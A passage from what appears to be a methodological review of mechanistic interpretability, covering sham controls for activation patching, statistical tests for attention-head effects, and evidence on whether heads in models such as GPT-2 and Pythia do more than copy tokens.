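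To find out where the harmful information was, they patched the residual stream at the second "John" in layers 3 to 5, using states from the same sentence with "Alice" in that position so that no name repeated. They then replaced the same states with random vectors, drawn separately for each prompt and layer and scaled to the length of the state they replaced. They also put random vectors at other positions. The table shows how much each replacement changed the logit difference between the right name and the repeated one.

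| Replacement | Step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's state at the second "John" | +0.953 | −4.123 |
| Random vector at the second "John" | +0.920 | −4.126 |
| Random vector at the first "John" | +2.152 | +2.079 |
| Random vector at "Mary" | −3.536 | −9.063 |
| Random vector at the token after the first "John" | −0.815 | −4.450 |

The random vectors had practically the same effect as the donor patch even though they contain no name, so what replaces the original state hardly matters for this score. Dahiya and Blondin conclude that the effect comes from disrupting that state, which helps the early model and harms the mature one. Without the random vectors, the donor patch result could be misread as evidence that information about "Alice" had entered the model and changed its answer.

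Of the positions tested, only the second "John" has an effect that changes sign during training, which supports the claim that its role reverses. The size of the effect would have been poor evidence, because in the mature model the token after the first "John", included as a neutral comparison, had a slightly larger effect. That position may not be neutral, since a previous-token head would write information about "John" there for an induction head to use.

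This experiment replaced the whole residual stream, so it doesn't isolate a head. The same problem can arise with a single head whenever the score measures only whether the original answer became less likely. A donor that should produce a specific new answer, such as w5 in the running example, makes a stronger test because there is no particular reason to expect a random vector to favour w5.

### The controls by level

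The table lists the main controls for each level. A dash in the last column means that the argument for the control comes from the algebra in earlier sections, though researchers may have used the control too.

| Level | Control | Rival explanation | Result if the claim is true | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | The prompt's own activation | The code changes something else | No change, apart from rounding | — |
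| Activation | Random vector of equal length | Any disturbance this large would do | Much smaller effect, with no shift to the donor's answer | Dahiya and Blondin, for the residual stream |
| Activation | Donor with the same pattern but other tokens | The patch carries particular tokens | The effect survives if the head carries the pattern | Wessel |
| Activation | Random heads | Changing any head would do | The head's effect is far outside the random range | Huang |
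| Activation | Random heads from the same layer | Any head in that layer would do | The head's effect is far outside the layer's range | Huang |
| Projected contribution | Random direction, matched in length after $W_O$ | Later layers react to any write this large | Much smaller effect | Wessel, for a sum of 29 heads |
| Projected contribution | The head's write from another source position | Changing any part of the write would do | The answer responds mainly to the write from the claimed position | — |
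| Logits | Unrelated answers | The patch promotes or suppresses words in general | The predicted answer gains on unrelated words too | Dahiya and Blondin |
| Logits | Off-target task | Removing the head damages the model generally | The extra damage to the target task exceeds that for random heads | Huang |

No study needs every row. For example, a researcher who claims only that the model relies on a head needs to know what removing other heads would do, but doesn't need a donor with other tokens.

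### Shams at the activation

In the simplest sham control, the researcher records the head's activation $z_h$, writes it back during a second run of the same prompt, and compares the logits from the two runs. If the logits differ by more than rounding error, the code may have recorded one position and written to another, or left dropout on.

Self-patching can't replace the hook tests because it misses some serious mistakes. Writing a value back to where it came from changes nothing, so code will pass even if it consistently selects the wrong head or slices the output of the projection instead of its input. Huang found the second mistake.

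For a random vector, "equal length" can mean the length of the donor's activation or the length of the change the donor makes. Suppose the target's and donor's activations both have length 10 but differ by a vector of length only 2, because most of what the head writes is the same on both prompts. A random vector of length 10 in 64 dimensions will be nearly perpendicular to the target's activation, so swapping it in moves the activation by about $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14$, seven times as far as the donor does. If this sham damages the model, the cause could simply be the size of the change.

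It is fairer to match the length of the change. With $r$ as a random direction of length 1, the sham activation is

$$z_{\text{sham}} = z_h + \lVert z'_h - z_h \rVert\, r ,$$

where $z'_h$ is the donor's activation. Even this can be misleading if the output projection shrinks the random change more than the real one, so the final match has to be after $W_O$. Dahiya and Blondin matched the length of the whole state, so their random vectors probably moved it further than their donor did. That the effects were nevertheless almost equal suggests that, once the original information was gone, moving the state further made little difference.

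### Donors with other tokens

A shuffled-token donor keeps a prompt's abstract pattern but changes its tokens. Wessel used such donors to test the heads thought to apply the ABA and ABB patterns. The target prompt had one example of the pattern and the donor had ten. In the matched condition, the target's example also appeared in the donor, while in the shuffled condition the two prompts shared no tokens. The table gives accuracy on the ABA pattern after patching these heads at the same time.

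| Model | No patch | Matched donor | Shuffled donor | Share of the gain that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 100% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 69% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 52% |

The last column divides the gain from the shuffled donor by the gain from the matched one. In Llama, almost none of the gain seems to depend on the tokens, while in Qwen about half of it does. The patch probably doesn't just insert the answer, because the right answer doesn't appear in the shuffled donor.

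The expected result depends on the claim. A shuffled donor should still work if the head carries the pattern, but if the head carries the word "cloud", a donor without that word should not promote "cloud". The researcher needs to decide which result would support the claim before running the test, since either could otherwise be taken as support. Donors that share only the answer, or only the computation, allow a finer comparison.

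### Shams after the output projection

A random vector in the residual stream isn't a realistic sham for one head, because most of it lies outside the directions that the head can write. A better method is to draw a random activation $u$, project it, and then rescale the result:

$$c_{\text{sham}} = \lVert c'_h - c_h \rVert\, \frac{u W_O^h}{\lVert u W_O^h \rVert} .$$

$c_h$ and $c'_h$ are the head's contributions on the target and donor prompts. Adding $c_{\text{sham}}$ to the stream changes it by the same length as the real patch, in a direction the head could write. But the head may never use that direction on real text. Using the difference between the head's contributions on two unrelated prompts, rescaled to the same length, avoids this problem.

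Wessel tested 29 heads in Gemma 2-2B together, using random vectors of matched length as the sham. For each rule, the study averaged each head's contribution over prompts with ten examples, summed the averages into one vector, multiplied it by 25 and inserted it into prompts with no examples. Accuracy rose from 1% to 86% on ABA and from 11% to 88.5% on ABB. With the random vectors, accuracy was 0% on ABA and 0.5% on ABB.

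So a general disturbance can't account for the gains. But the random vector nearly eliminated the 11% that the model scored on ABB without help, so at this strength the comparison is partly between a meaningful vector and a destructive one. Inserting the other rule's vector would be a stricter sham, because the same heads write it and it should make the model give the other rule's answer.

When a head reads from several positions, the other source positions can serve as shams. In the running example, the claim might be that the head at position 8 raises the logit of "cloud" because of what it reads at position 4. The researcher can subtract the term from that position, $A_{84} v_4 W_O^h$, and measure how far the logit falls. The sham subtracts the "river" term from position 1 instead, scaled down from 3 to 1.8 to match the length of the position 4 term. Both terms pass through the same value-output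 map, so this sham is more like the real term than a random vector would be. If the logit falls as much either way, the result doesn't depend on what the head read at position 4.

### Comparing a head with other heads

Huang tested whether ablating the five selected heads in GPT-2 small had a larger effect than ablating random or layer-matched heads. Three of the five were in the first layer, one was in the second and one was in the last. Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half before measuring any head, then selected the heads on the first half and measured their effects on the held-out second half.

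The random control consisted of 1,000 sets of five heads drawn from all 144. For the layer-matched control, Huang drew another 1,000 sets, each with three heads from the first layer, one from the second and one from the last. Each layer-matched set had five different heads and included none of the selected heads.

| Heads | Average loss on held-out prompts | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 nats | 0.353 to 0.474 (95% interval over prompts) |
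| Random sets | 0.029 nats | −0.033 to 0.113 (middle 90% of draws) |
| Layer-matched sets | 0.051 nats | 0.001 to 0.098 (middle 90% of draws) |

None of the 1,000 draws in either control reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001 for both. The layer-matched sets did slightly more damage than the random ones, but the selected heads did about eight times as much damage as the layer-matched sets. The layers of the selected heads therefore account for little of the effect.

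These figures are averages of single-head effects. Huang calculated the controls from the 144 effects already measured, without running the model again, so the experiment doesn't show what removing five heads together would do. The average also doesn't show that each of the five heads matters, because it would be the same if one head caused a loss of 1.5 nats and the other four caused 0.14 each. A researcher making a claim about one head has to report that head's own effect.

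Patching random heads can also change accuracy. In Wessel's one-example ABA test, patching all the heads in the supposed circuit raised Llama's accuracy from 59.5% to 94.5%. Patching the same number of random heads from outside the circuit raised it to 66.5%. The circuit patch therefore beat the unpatched model by 35 points but the sham by only 28. In Gemma, the random patch lowered accuracy from 16.5% to 9%.

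### How much a small p-value shows

Huang calculated the p-values as

$$p = \frac{k + 1}{B + 1} ,$$

where $B$ is the number of random draws and $k$ is the number with an effect at least as large as the selected heads' effect. Adding 1 counts the observed result among the draws, so $p$ can never be zero. With $k = 0$ and $B = 1{,}000$, $p$ is 1/1,001, or about 0.001.

The small p-value was close to inevitable. The two halves of the data ranked the 144 heads almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so the top five heads on one half were bound to be near the top on the other. Hardly any of the about 481 million possible sets of five could score higher. The layer-matched sets were even less likely to, because every head in them had ranked below all five selected heads on the first half.

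So the p-value establishes only that differences between heads are reproducible. The top five heads of almost any model with such differences would pass this test, whether or not they had a distinct role. The effect size is more informative. It is 0.412 nats, more than three times the 95th percentile of the random sets.

A single head can't reach such a low p-value by ranking. There are only 143 other heads to compare it with, so even the head with the largest effect gets

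$$p = \frac{0 + 1}{143 + 1} = \frac{1}{144} \approx 0.007 .$$

Drawing 1,000 times from the other 143 heads would appear to give a p-value of 0.001, but it would count the same heads repeatedly. The number of heads limits how small the p-value can be in a comparison between heads. A test against random vectors, or one that measures variation over prompts, can give a smaller p-value.

Testing every head makes false positives more likely. If none of the 144 heads has an effect and the researcher tests each at the 0.05 level, about seven will pass by chance ($144 \times 0.05 = 7.2$). The standard Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 1/2,880. A test with random draws would then need at least 2,879 draws per head to produce a p-value that small.

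Choosing the head with the largest measured effect also exaggerates that effect. Suppose none of the heads matters and each measurement has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The largest of 144 independent measurements will be about 0.13 nats on average. On held-out data, the same head's measured effect will average zero. A researcher who selects one head using half the data and tests only that head on the other half has run a single test, so they don't need to correct for the other 143 heads.

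Wessel instead tested all heads together with a permutation test. A head's score on each pair of prompts was the change in logit difference after a patch. If a head carries no information about the rule, its scores should be as likely to be positive as negative. Wessel therefore flipped the signs at random, recalculated every head's average and recorded the largest average in the model. Wessel repeated this 5,000 times and used the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold. If no head had a real effect, the chance of any head passing would be about 5%. In Gemma 2-2B, 29 of 208 heads passed on prompts with ten examples.

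This procedure tests whether a head's average effect differs from zero, which is weaker than showing that the head stands out from others. Suppose a head has an average effect of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompt pairs. The average is about 2.4 standard errors from zero with 200 pairs and about 7.5 with 2,000, although the effect is no larger.

Held-out data can only reveal that a head relies on a particular feature if that feature differs between the two sets. Huang's held-out prompts had new combinations of words but the same eight-token format, so a head that relied on the format would pass on both halves. Dahiya and Blondin tested their selected heads on names and sentence templates that weren't used to select them. They also calculated intervals by resampling templates first and then prompts, because prompts that share a template aren't independent. These intervals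 are uncertain because there were only three or four groups of templates.

### Unrelated answers

A control at the logits can show that a positive result supports a narrower claim than it first appears to. Dahiya and Blondin use the three-answer margin described in the previous section, with a name absent from the prompt as the unrelated answer. When they replaced the output of supposed copying heads, the right name gained on the repeated one in all four early models, and every 95% interval was above zero. The three-answer margin also rose in all four, but its interval was above zero in only two. In the other two, the evidence is clear that the right name gained on the repeated one, but not that it gained on names in general.

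### Off-target tasks

Huang's off-target task was simple addition. The measure of specificity, the loss on held-out copying prompts minus the loss on addition, was 0.139 nats for the five selected heads. Removing one of them therefore cost an average of

$$0.412 - 0.139 = 0.273 \text{ nats}$$

on addition. For random sets, the same subtraction gives $0.029 - 0.011 = 0.018$ nats. The selected heads therefore damaged addition about 15 times as much as random heads did, even though Huang had selected them only for their effect on copying.

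The middle 90% of random sets had specificity values from −0.130 to 0.163, and 77 of 1,000 sets reached at least 0.139 (p = 0.078). In the larger run, with 500 examples per task, p rose to 0.274. Huang had decided in advance to report that run regardless of the result.

Adding prompts doesn't automatically lower the p-value. It makes the estimate of each head's effect more precise, but the null distribution still includes the real differences between heads. Unlike the test for a large effect, this test had a real chance of failing, because Huang had not selected the heads for specificity.

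Intervening on the five heads selected in DistilGPT2 lowered log-probability by 0.586 nats on copying but only 0.094 nats on addition (calculated by subtraction). The specificity of 0.492 nats exceeded that of all 1,000 random sets, so p was again 0.001. General damage is a serious rival explanation for the heads in GPT-2 small but a much weaker one for those in DistilGPT2.

Losses in nats may not be comparable across the two tasks. As the previous section showed, the same fall in the right answer's logit lowers its log-probability more when that answer starts out improbable, as it does on addition. Converting to log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$ with $p$ now the answer's probability, removes this effect if all other logits stay fixed. Computed from the average log-probabilities, the losses in log-odds are about 0.64 on copying and 0.27 on addition, and the gap grows from 0.139 to 0.37.

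That calculation is rough because it uses averages instead of individual prompts. It also doesn't show that the heads are specific to copying. The conversion would enlarge the random heads' copying effects too, by a factor of nearly 1.8 for small effects, so the p-value could rise or fall. Huang would have to repeat the comparison on the new scale to find out.

Addition is also a weak off-target task because the model gets none of the problems right. An ablation can lower the right sum's probability just by making all numbers less likely, without disturbing any calculation. Measuring the logit difference between the right sum and a wrong one would rule this out. An even better control would use several tasks that the model can do, with answers about as probable as those in the copying task.

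### When random heads do more damage

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), random heads seemed to matter more than the heads with a claimed role. The study examined Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Its tokens represent genes, and some researchers interpret attention between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other.

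Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched a database of known regulatory links, then zeroed the top heads and measured how well the model's attention predicted which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene. Before any ablation, the AUROC for this prediction was 0.704, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Number of heads removed | Drop for "regulatory" heads | Drop for random heads |
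|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0000 (p = 0.94) | 0.0029 (p = 0.009) |
| 20 | 0.0003 (p = 0.60) | 0.0071 (p < 10⁻⁸) |
| 50 | 0.0021 (p = 0.10) | 0.0002 (p = 0.35) |

The random heads show that the score can respond to ablation. Without them, the null results could have meant that the score was too insensitive. Kendiukhov concludes from the 20-head comparison that the "regulatory" heads are less important than random ones.

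The other rows make this conclusion doubtful. Removing 50 random heads did less damage than removing 20, so the result seems to depend on which heads were drawn. In an earlier series, only one of three random repeats caused a significant drop. The very small p-value for 20 heads measures how consistently the score fell across 280 suppressed genes, not whether another 20 random heads would have the same effect. Testing that would require many random draws, as in Huang's experiment.

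Differences between layers may explain much of the pattern. The score of 0.704 is the one reported for attention in layer 13. If the study also used that layer to score the ablated model, removing heads in later layers could not have changed the score. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left it unchanged to four decimal places, as did disabling the MLP in layer 15, whereas disabling the MLP in layer 8 lowered it. Regulatory information was strongest in late layers, while random heads would come from all layers. Kendiukhov instead attributes the null results to redundancy across the network. A layer-matched control would help decide between the two explanations.

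### Repeating the selection with noise

Random heads are a lenient comparison when the selection procedure favours heads to which the output is especially sensitive. Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, ran a sham version of the selection procedure. On 32 arithmetic word problems, they recorded activations while Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, wrote out its reasoning, then patched them into runs where it answered directly. For each problem, they selected the heads whose patches brought the output closest to that of the run with reasoning.

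They then zeroed the selected heads. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of random heads, as well as heads chosen by repeating the selection with random activations.

| Heads zeroed | Correct with written reasoning | Correct when answering directly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
| Selected with real activations | 0 | 4 |
| Selected with random activations | 4 | 2 |
| Random heads | 12 | 5 |

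When the model answered directly, it got six fewer answers right with the selected heads zeroed and five fewer with random heads zeroed, so the selected heads appear barely more important than random ones. With written reasoning, zeroing the selected heads did much more damage than zeroing random heads, but only slightly more than zeroing the heads selected with noise. The model solved four problems with the noise-selected heads zeroed and none with the selected heads zeroed (p = 0.125, two-sided sign test).

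Dura and colleagues acknowledge that the noise-based selection can favour heads that are sensitive to any perturbation. They attribute the small gaps between conditions partly to how few problems they used and how few heads they selected. That may be right, but with 32 problems the experiment can't distinguish heads that support reasoning from heads that are easy to disrupt.

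## When does the evidence show that a head does more than copy?

A head can matter for an answer just by copying, which means raising the logit of a token it attends to. Copying is common in language models, so it is the default explanation, and a claim that a head does more needs evidence that copying can't explain. Whether a result provides that evidence depends on the comparison used.

The weakest test compares a head's copy score with the scores of ordinary heads, which shows only whether the head is unusually good at copying. A stricter test compares the head's measured effect with the effect predicted by the rule "raise the attended token". Only effects that the rule fails to predict can support a claim that the head does more than copy. If activation patching makes the model give the donor's answer, the head may have carried over the finished answer rather than a step in working it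 out. A donor with the same answer as the target can help check this.

### Copy scores

Wang and colleagues computed a copy score for heads in GPT-2 small as follows.

1. Take the residual stream at the position of a name, just after the first MLP layer.
2. Multiply it by the head's value-output map. The result is what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name.
3. Apply the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix to get a logit for every token.
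4. Count a success if the name is among the five highest logits. The copy score is the share of successes in 1,000 samples.

The three heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John task, called name movers, all scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers reversed the sign of the map for the two heads that lower the right name's logit and got 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

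The average head's score is a better baseline than chance. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so a random ranking would put the name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. A head that scored 15% would do more than 1,000 times better than chance but still be unremarkable for this model.

Olsson and colleagues measure copying while the model runs on repeated random tokens. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) follows their protocol with 200 sequences of 50 tokens, each repeated once. At every position in the second copy, Liu calculates the head's direct logit attribution to the token that came next in the first copy. Liu then multiplies this copying score by the head's prefix-matching score, which measures whether the head attends to that token. The combined score uses the head's real attention, whereas Wang and colleagues' score assumes perfect attention and can be high for a head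 that never attends to names in real prompts.

Neither score is causal evidence, because neither calculation changes anything in the model. Wang and colleagues' score, which comes almost entirely from the weights, also barely depends on the size of the head's output, because the normalisation in step 3 rescales it. If the output were a thousand times smaller, the head would get nearly the same score but have almost no effect on the answer.

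Wang and colleagues therefore tested the effect separately, using path patching. They replaced each head's output with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, but only along paths that reach the logits directly or through MLP layers. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference when patched, and the three that caused the largest drops were the name movers.

These results show that name movers copy and that their copying matters, but not that a name mover works out which name is right. In Wang and colleagues' account, other heads change the name movers' queries, which makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". The name movers then copy whatever they attend to.

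### What copying alone predicts

To find out whether a head does more than copy, a researcher needs to know what pure copying would do to all the logits, not only to the copied token's. Let $t_j$ be the token at position $j$ and $u_{t_j}$ its column of the unembedding matrix. The copying part of a head's contribution at position $i$ is then

$$c_{\text{copy}} = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\big[A_{ij}\, v_j W_O^h \cdot u_{t_j}\big]_+}{\lVert u_{t_j}\rVert^2}\; u_{t_j} ,$$

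where $[\;]_+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Each source token contributes only along its own column, and only if the head raises its logit.

Copying one token also raises the logits of tokens with similar columns. If a head copies token $t$ and raises its logit by $\Delta_t$, the logit of another token $y$ changes by

$$\Delta_y = \frac{u_y \cdot u_t}{\lVert u_t \rVert^2}\,\Delta_t .$$

A head that copies one word can also raise the logits of words with similar unembedding columns. Suppose a head attends to "cloud" and raises its logit by 1.8, and the logit of "rain", which isn't in the prompt, goes up by 1.2. If the two words' unembedding columns have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.5, copying "cloud" raises "rain" by 0.9. Only the remaining 0.3 needs another explanation, such as a learned link between clouds and weather.

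### Showing that heads copy a name

Dahiya and Blondin ran the most careful test of copying, on the early Pythia models that prefer the repeated name, "John", in the Mary-and-John task. They suspected that some heads were copying "John" to the last position. To find these heads, they replaced each head's output in turn and kept those whose replacement raised both the probability of the right name and the three-answer margin. They ranked these heads on a second set of prompts and then froze the list, so later results could not affect which heads were on it.

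They next replaced all the listed heads' outputs at the last position with fixed averages. They averaged each head's output over prompts in which no name repeats, with many names in both orders, because an output from a single other prompt could have inserted a rival name. The averaging prompts shared no names or sentence templates with the final test prompts.

As reported in the previous section, the right name gained on the repeated one. This shows that the heads' prompt-specific output was harmful at the training step where each model did worst, but not what that output contained.

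In a second experiment, Dahiya and Blondin tested whether the listed heads copy the name they read at the first "John". The donor prompt had the other name at that position and kept the second "John". They took the heads' value vectors at the first position from the donor prompt and put them into the target prompt. If the heads copy the name, the logit of "John" should fall and the logit of the other name should rise.

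| Model | Heads replaced | Change in lead of right name, average output | Change in repeated name's logit, value swap | Change in other name's logit, value swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, separate training run | 12 of 144 | +0.180 | −0.478 | +0.550 |
| Pythia-160M | 21 of 144 | +0.804 | −2.025 | +2.257 |
| Pythia-410M | 17 of 384 | +0.285 | −0.732 | +0.754 |
| Pythia-1B | 22 of 128 | +0.381 | −0.364 | +0.417 |

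The rise in the other name's logit is the important result. General damage could lower the logit of "John", but there is no reason to expect it to raise the logit of the one name that the swap introduced. The three-answer margin also rose in all four models, by 0.212 to 0.972, and every 95% interval was above zero.

Dahiya and Blondin also tested whether the model does something more elaborate with the repetition, such as noticing that the two names match and giving the matching name an extra boost. Let $z_{11}$ be a name's logit when it is in both positions, $z_{10}$ and $z_{01}$ its logits when it is only in the first or only in the second, and $z_{00}$ its logit when it is in neither. A boost for matching names would make

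$$I = z_{11} - z_{10} - z_{01} + z_{00}$$

positive. It was negative in all four models, between −1.250 and −0.335. Plain copying can account for a negative value, because a head has a fixed amount of attention to divide between the two occurrences.

A direction in the residual stream at the second "John" distinguishes repeated names from new ones, but subtracting it lowered Pythia-160M's accuracy from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%. So the model represents the repetition, but that direction doesn't cause the wrong answers.

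The researchers tested whether the selected heads were special by comparing them with 200 sets of other heads from the same layers. The comparison heads were matched on six properties, including how much they attend to each name and how strongly they write towards the repeated one. In the released Pythia-160M, replacing the selected heads improved the right name's lead by 1.092, while no comparison set improved it by more than 0.056. In the separately trained model, the selected heads improved it by 0.319 and the best comparison set by 0.316. This second result weakens the case for those particular heads more than the case for copying, since heads matched on these properties may well copy too.

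All of this evidence is about groups of 12 to 22 heads. The screen used only the sign of each head's effect, so it could include heads with tiny effects. Dahiya and Blondin accept that heads in a group may have different roles. The value swap can't show whether a given head writes the name straight to the logits or passes it to a later head that does.

### When the answer differs from the attended token

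One sign that a head does more than copy is that it attends to one token and promotes a different one. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) built LOCOS to detect such heads. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a fact in a long text and asks a question that the model can answer only by understanding the fact. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes the answer "Yuki", a person's name.

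Earlier detectors score heads by where they attend. LOCOS scores what each head writes from each position towards the correct answer token $y$:

$$\phi_j = A_{ij}\, v_j W_O^h \cdot u_y .$$

To find heads that get the answer from the needle in particular, LOCOS subtracts what the head writes from everywhere else, scaled to the needle's length. If the needle has $n$ tokens and the model can attend to $N$ positions, the score for one answer token is

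$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j ,$$

and a head's final score is the average over all correct answer tokens. If a needle of 10 tokens contributes 1.3 and the 1,000 other tokens together contribute 5, the score is $1.3 - 0.01 \cdot 5 = 1.25$. The subtraction removes heads that push towards the answer wherever they look.

Gema and colleagues tested the top heads by replacing their queries with an average query and scoring the model's answers on 800 new trials. The score, ROUGE-L, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much wording an answer shares, in the same order, with the reference answer. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B with 50 heads disabled.

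| How the 50 heads were chosen | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| LOCOS formula with attention weights in place of $\phi$ | 0.148 |
| Attention to tokens that match the output, on a literal retrieval task | 0.292 |
| Attention to tokens that match the output, on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

The score stayed between 0.358 and 0.402 however many random heads the researchers disabled. When they disabled the LOCOS heads, the model still performed near its normal level on simple arithmetic and on recall of knowledge stored in its weights, so general damage doesn't explain the collapse.

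The second and third rows of results are the most relevant here because the two methods differ only in whether they consider what the head writes. Disabling the heads chosen by LOCOS, which does consider it, did more damage than disabling those chosen by the attention version in three of the six models tested, and about as much in two. In Gemma-3-27B it did less damage. With 20 heads disabled, ROUGE-L fell to 0.369 for LOCOS and to 0.118 for the attention version.

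It is less clear whether the LOCOS heads do more than copy. The name "Yuki" must appear somewhere in the prompt, because the model has no other source of information about Yuki. If the name is in the needle, a head that only copies it from there will also get a high score, because the formula sums over the whole needle. Gema and colleagues concede that the top heads aren't strictly non-literal, since disabling them also hurt literal retrieval in five of the six models. The score would be a much better test of the claim if it left out every position whose token is the answer.

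They also consider the objection that their result is circular, since removing heads that write towards the answer will make the answer less likely. In reply, they disabled the heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as writing towards the answer mostly from outside the needle. This did no more damage than disabling random heads. But a head also gets a negative score if it reads the answer in the needle and lowers the answer's logit, and disabling such a head shouldn't hurt retrieval. The control would be more convincing if it used only heads that raise the answer's logit.

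The LOCOS ranking also doesn't reliably identify individual heads. When the researchers ranked heads by activation patching instead, only two of the top ten matched in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They recommend treating the LOCOS heads as a set that matters collectively.

### When the answer isn't in the prompt

A task whose answer appears nowhere in the prompt avoids the problem with "Yuki". Yin and Steinhardt (2025) describe the tasks in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* this way. The model sees ten input-output examples of a task and must then give the output for a new input. The paper compares induction heads with function-vector heads, which seem to carry a compact description of the task.

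To find the function-vector heads, they averaged each head's activation over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the outputs among the examples in a prompt, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task correctly, and inserted the average. The head's score is the resulting rise in the right answer's probability:

$$S_{\text{FV}} = p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt},\ z_h = \bar z_h\big) - p\big(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt}\big) .$$

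$\bar z_h$ is an average over prompts with different answers, so it can't contain the answer to the prompt under test, which is a clear advantage over a patch from a single donor. However, on a task such as naming a country's capital, the score would still count a head that makes all capitals more likely.

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found that they were mostly different heads. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the scores were correlated, and the top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores could therefore also remove heads with a function-vector role.

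They therefore removed induction heads but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. They suggest that earlier studies may have credited induction heads with the effects of heads that score highly on both measures. That would change how to interpret Crosbie and Shutova's finding that few-shot performance depends on induction heads.

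The result depends on what the researcher measures. Olsson and colleagues had used the difference in prediction error between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. By that measure, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing either group had about the same effect on few-shot accuracy.

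This is good evidence that the larger models need more than strong induction heads to follow examples, but it doesn't prove that any particular function-vector head does more than copy. The experiments removed 1% to 20% of all heads at a time. The induction score also measures only attention, so a head can score highly without copying. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, and that their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. A head may therefore have a mixed role for part of training.

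### Keeping only the copying rule

The most direct way to test whether a head does more than a simple rule describes is to delete everything the rule doesn't cover and measure what is lost. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Copy Suppression* for head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the right name's logit in the Mary-and-John task. They argue that this odd behaviour is an instance of a general rule: when earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text, the head attends to that token and lowers its logit.

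For instance, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and suppresses that prediction, which makes "war" more likely.

The weights fit this description. For 84.70% of tokens in the vocabulary, attending to the token makes its own logit one of the ten that fall most. The head's attention also fits, because when the researchers compared a query for one predicted token with keys for every token in the vocabulary, the key for that same token scored highest 95.72% of the time. The match was much weaker when the query represented a token in the text instead of a prediction, so the head doesn't just match repeated words.

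McDougall and colleagues then tested the rule on real text with an ablation that keeps copy suppression and removes everything else.

1. At each position, find the 5% of source tokens that earlier layers most strongly predict as the next token. To read these predictions, apply the unembedding matrix to the residual stream before the last layer, a technique called the logit lens.
2. Replace what the head writes from all other source tokens with an average.
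3. For each remaining source token, keep only the part of the write that lies along that token's own column of the unembedding matrix, and only if it lowers the token's logit.

They compared the result with mean ablation of the head's direct effect, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero if they are identical. With $\bar D$ as the average divergence from the normal model's predictions,

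$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\bar D_{\text{rule only}}}{\bar D_{\text{mean ablation}}} = 76.9\% .$$

Restricting only the source tokens (steps 1 and 2) preserved 95.2% of the effect, so the head depends little on tokens that earlier layers don't predict. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%. The rule did best on the 1% of text where mean ablation changed the predictions most, explaining 88.1% of the effect there.

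Measured by the size of the logit changes, roughly half of the head's effect is still unaccounted for, even with 76.9% of the KL divergence explained. For small changes in the logits, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so the remaining 23.1% corresponds to missing logit changes about $\sqrt{0.231} \approx 0.48$ times as large as those caused by ablating the whole head.

The ablation also uses the head's real attention weights and the real size of each write. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token or by how much. A rule that had to predict these amounts would probably explain less.

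The missing part may not be a second function either. If the head suppresses "love" and also lowers "Love" and "loved", step 3 removes much of the effect on those variants, though most people would call that copy suppression too. To claim a second function, a researcher would have to name it and show that it accounts for some of the missing part.

### When copying explains a richer-looking role

Wang and colleagues had speculated that these heads help the model hedge its choice between names, and Olsson and colleagues had separately described "anti-induction" heads. McDougall and colleagues explain both with copy suppression, a single, simpler rule about tokens already in the text.

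Liu found a similar case in arithmetic. Small language models solve word problems much better when they write out their reasoning first, so one might expect the heads active at the final answer to combine the results of the earlier steps. Liu tested this on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using GSM8K problems they could solve. Each model received a finished piece of reasoning, sometimes with altered numbers, and only had to give the final answer.

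| Reasoning given to the model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Earlier numbers wrong, right answer still present | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
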